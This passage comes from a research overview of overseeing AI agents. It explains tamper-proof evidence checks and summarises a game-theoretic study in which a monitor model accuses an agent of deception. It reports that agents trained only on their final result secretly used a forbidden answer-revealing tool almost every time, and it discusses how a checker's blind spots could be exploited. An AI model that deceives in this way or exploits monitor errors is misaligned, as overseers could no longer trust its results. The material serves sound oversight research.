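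Cahyono's agents did much better at spotting faulty work, but the faults they faced had been planted in code. In PROVE, the faults are the model's own mistakes, and the same model may miss them again when it reviews the work, even with the complete log.

### What PROVE needs from its environment

PROVE needs an environment that can confirm the evidence arrived, using a check the agents can't tamper with. The rule "approve the code only after the tests pass" would qualify, but "approve the report only if its argument is convincing" wouldn't, because another judge would have to decide whether the evidence was good enough. The researchers suggest digitally signed tool outputs or logs that nobody can edit afterwards. Training also needs known answers to score verdicts on work that comes with a log and to reward the agents on their own tasks.

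MARCH could use part of this idea. A program could confirm that the evidence its checker quotes for each number appears in the documents, but it couldn't confirm that the passage supports the number.

### How accurate must the final checker be?

When evidence does take judgement to assess, the final check will sometimes be wrong. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, work out how much error honest behaviour can survive. In their game, an evaluator rewards an agent after seeing only part of what it did, usually the result. A second model, the monitor, reads the full record and either accuses the agent of deception or reports no problem. A fixed checker then scores the monitor's report:

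- +c for correctly exposing deception
- 0 for correctly reporting no problem
- −c for a false accusation or a missed deception

The monitor earns this score, and the agent loses λ times the score.

Let ε be the largest error in the checker's average score on any possible case. If the agent was honest, a perfect checker scores a correct report c higher than a false accusation. If the agent was deceptive, the gap is 2c. At worst, the checker's error lowers the correct report's score by ε and raises the wrong one's by ε, which leaves a gap of at least c − 2ε. The monitor therefore does best by reporting correctly if

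ε < c / 2

With c = 1 and ε = 0.4, a correct report of no problem scores at least −0.4 and a false accusation scores at most −0.6. With ε = 0.6, the false accusation could score higher. When the checker confuses the top and bottom scores, it is off by 2c, so the condition allows it to make this mistake less than 25% of the time.

The penalty also has to exceed what the agent gains from deception. In the simplest case, a dishonest agent deceives every time and raises its apparent reward by g. Honesty is then the best response if

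λ(c − 2ε) > g

With c = 1 and ε = 0.4, this requires λ > 5g, while a perfect checker would require only λ > g. A less accurate checker can therefore still deter deception, but only with a heavier penalty.

The researchers tested this on question answering, where the agent had a search tool and a forbidden tool that revealed the answers. After ordinary training on the final result, agents used the forbidden tool almost every time. With a monitor that learned alongside the agent, use of the forbidden tool fell to 0.0% for all three models tested, and they answered between 38% and 47% of questions correctly. When the monitor didn't learn, use of the forbidden tool ranged from 25% to 97%.

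The checker first confirms that the monitor's quotations appear in the record, then reasons about whether they support the accusation. With three different models as checker, the larger of its two error rates was between 8.8% and 24.3%, below the 25% limit. Without the quotation check, it approved 50.6% of the false accusations, and the agent went back to using the forbidden tool. These results fit the theory but don't show that its condition holds, because the theorem requires the error to stay below the limit in every possible case and the experiment measured averages. A checker that is wrong 9% of the time overall could still be wrong every time about one kind of deception, and training might lead agents to use it. The theorem also describes the game's equilibrium, and Li, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reaching an equilibrium in practice is still an open problem.

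A smaller monitor, with 3 billion weights, worked about as well against an agent with 8 billion. But the fixed checker behind it still had 8 billion weights, so the experiment doesn't show that a weak model can supervise a stronger one without help.
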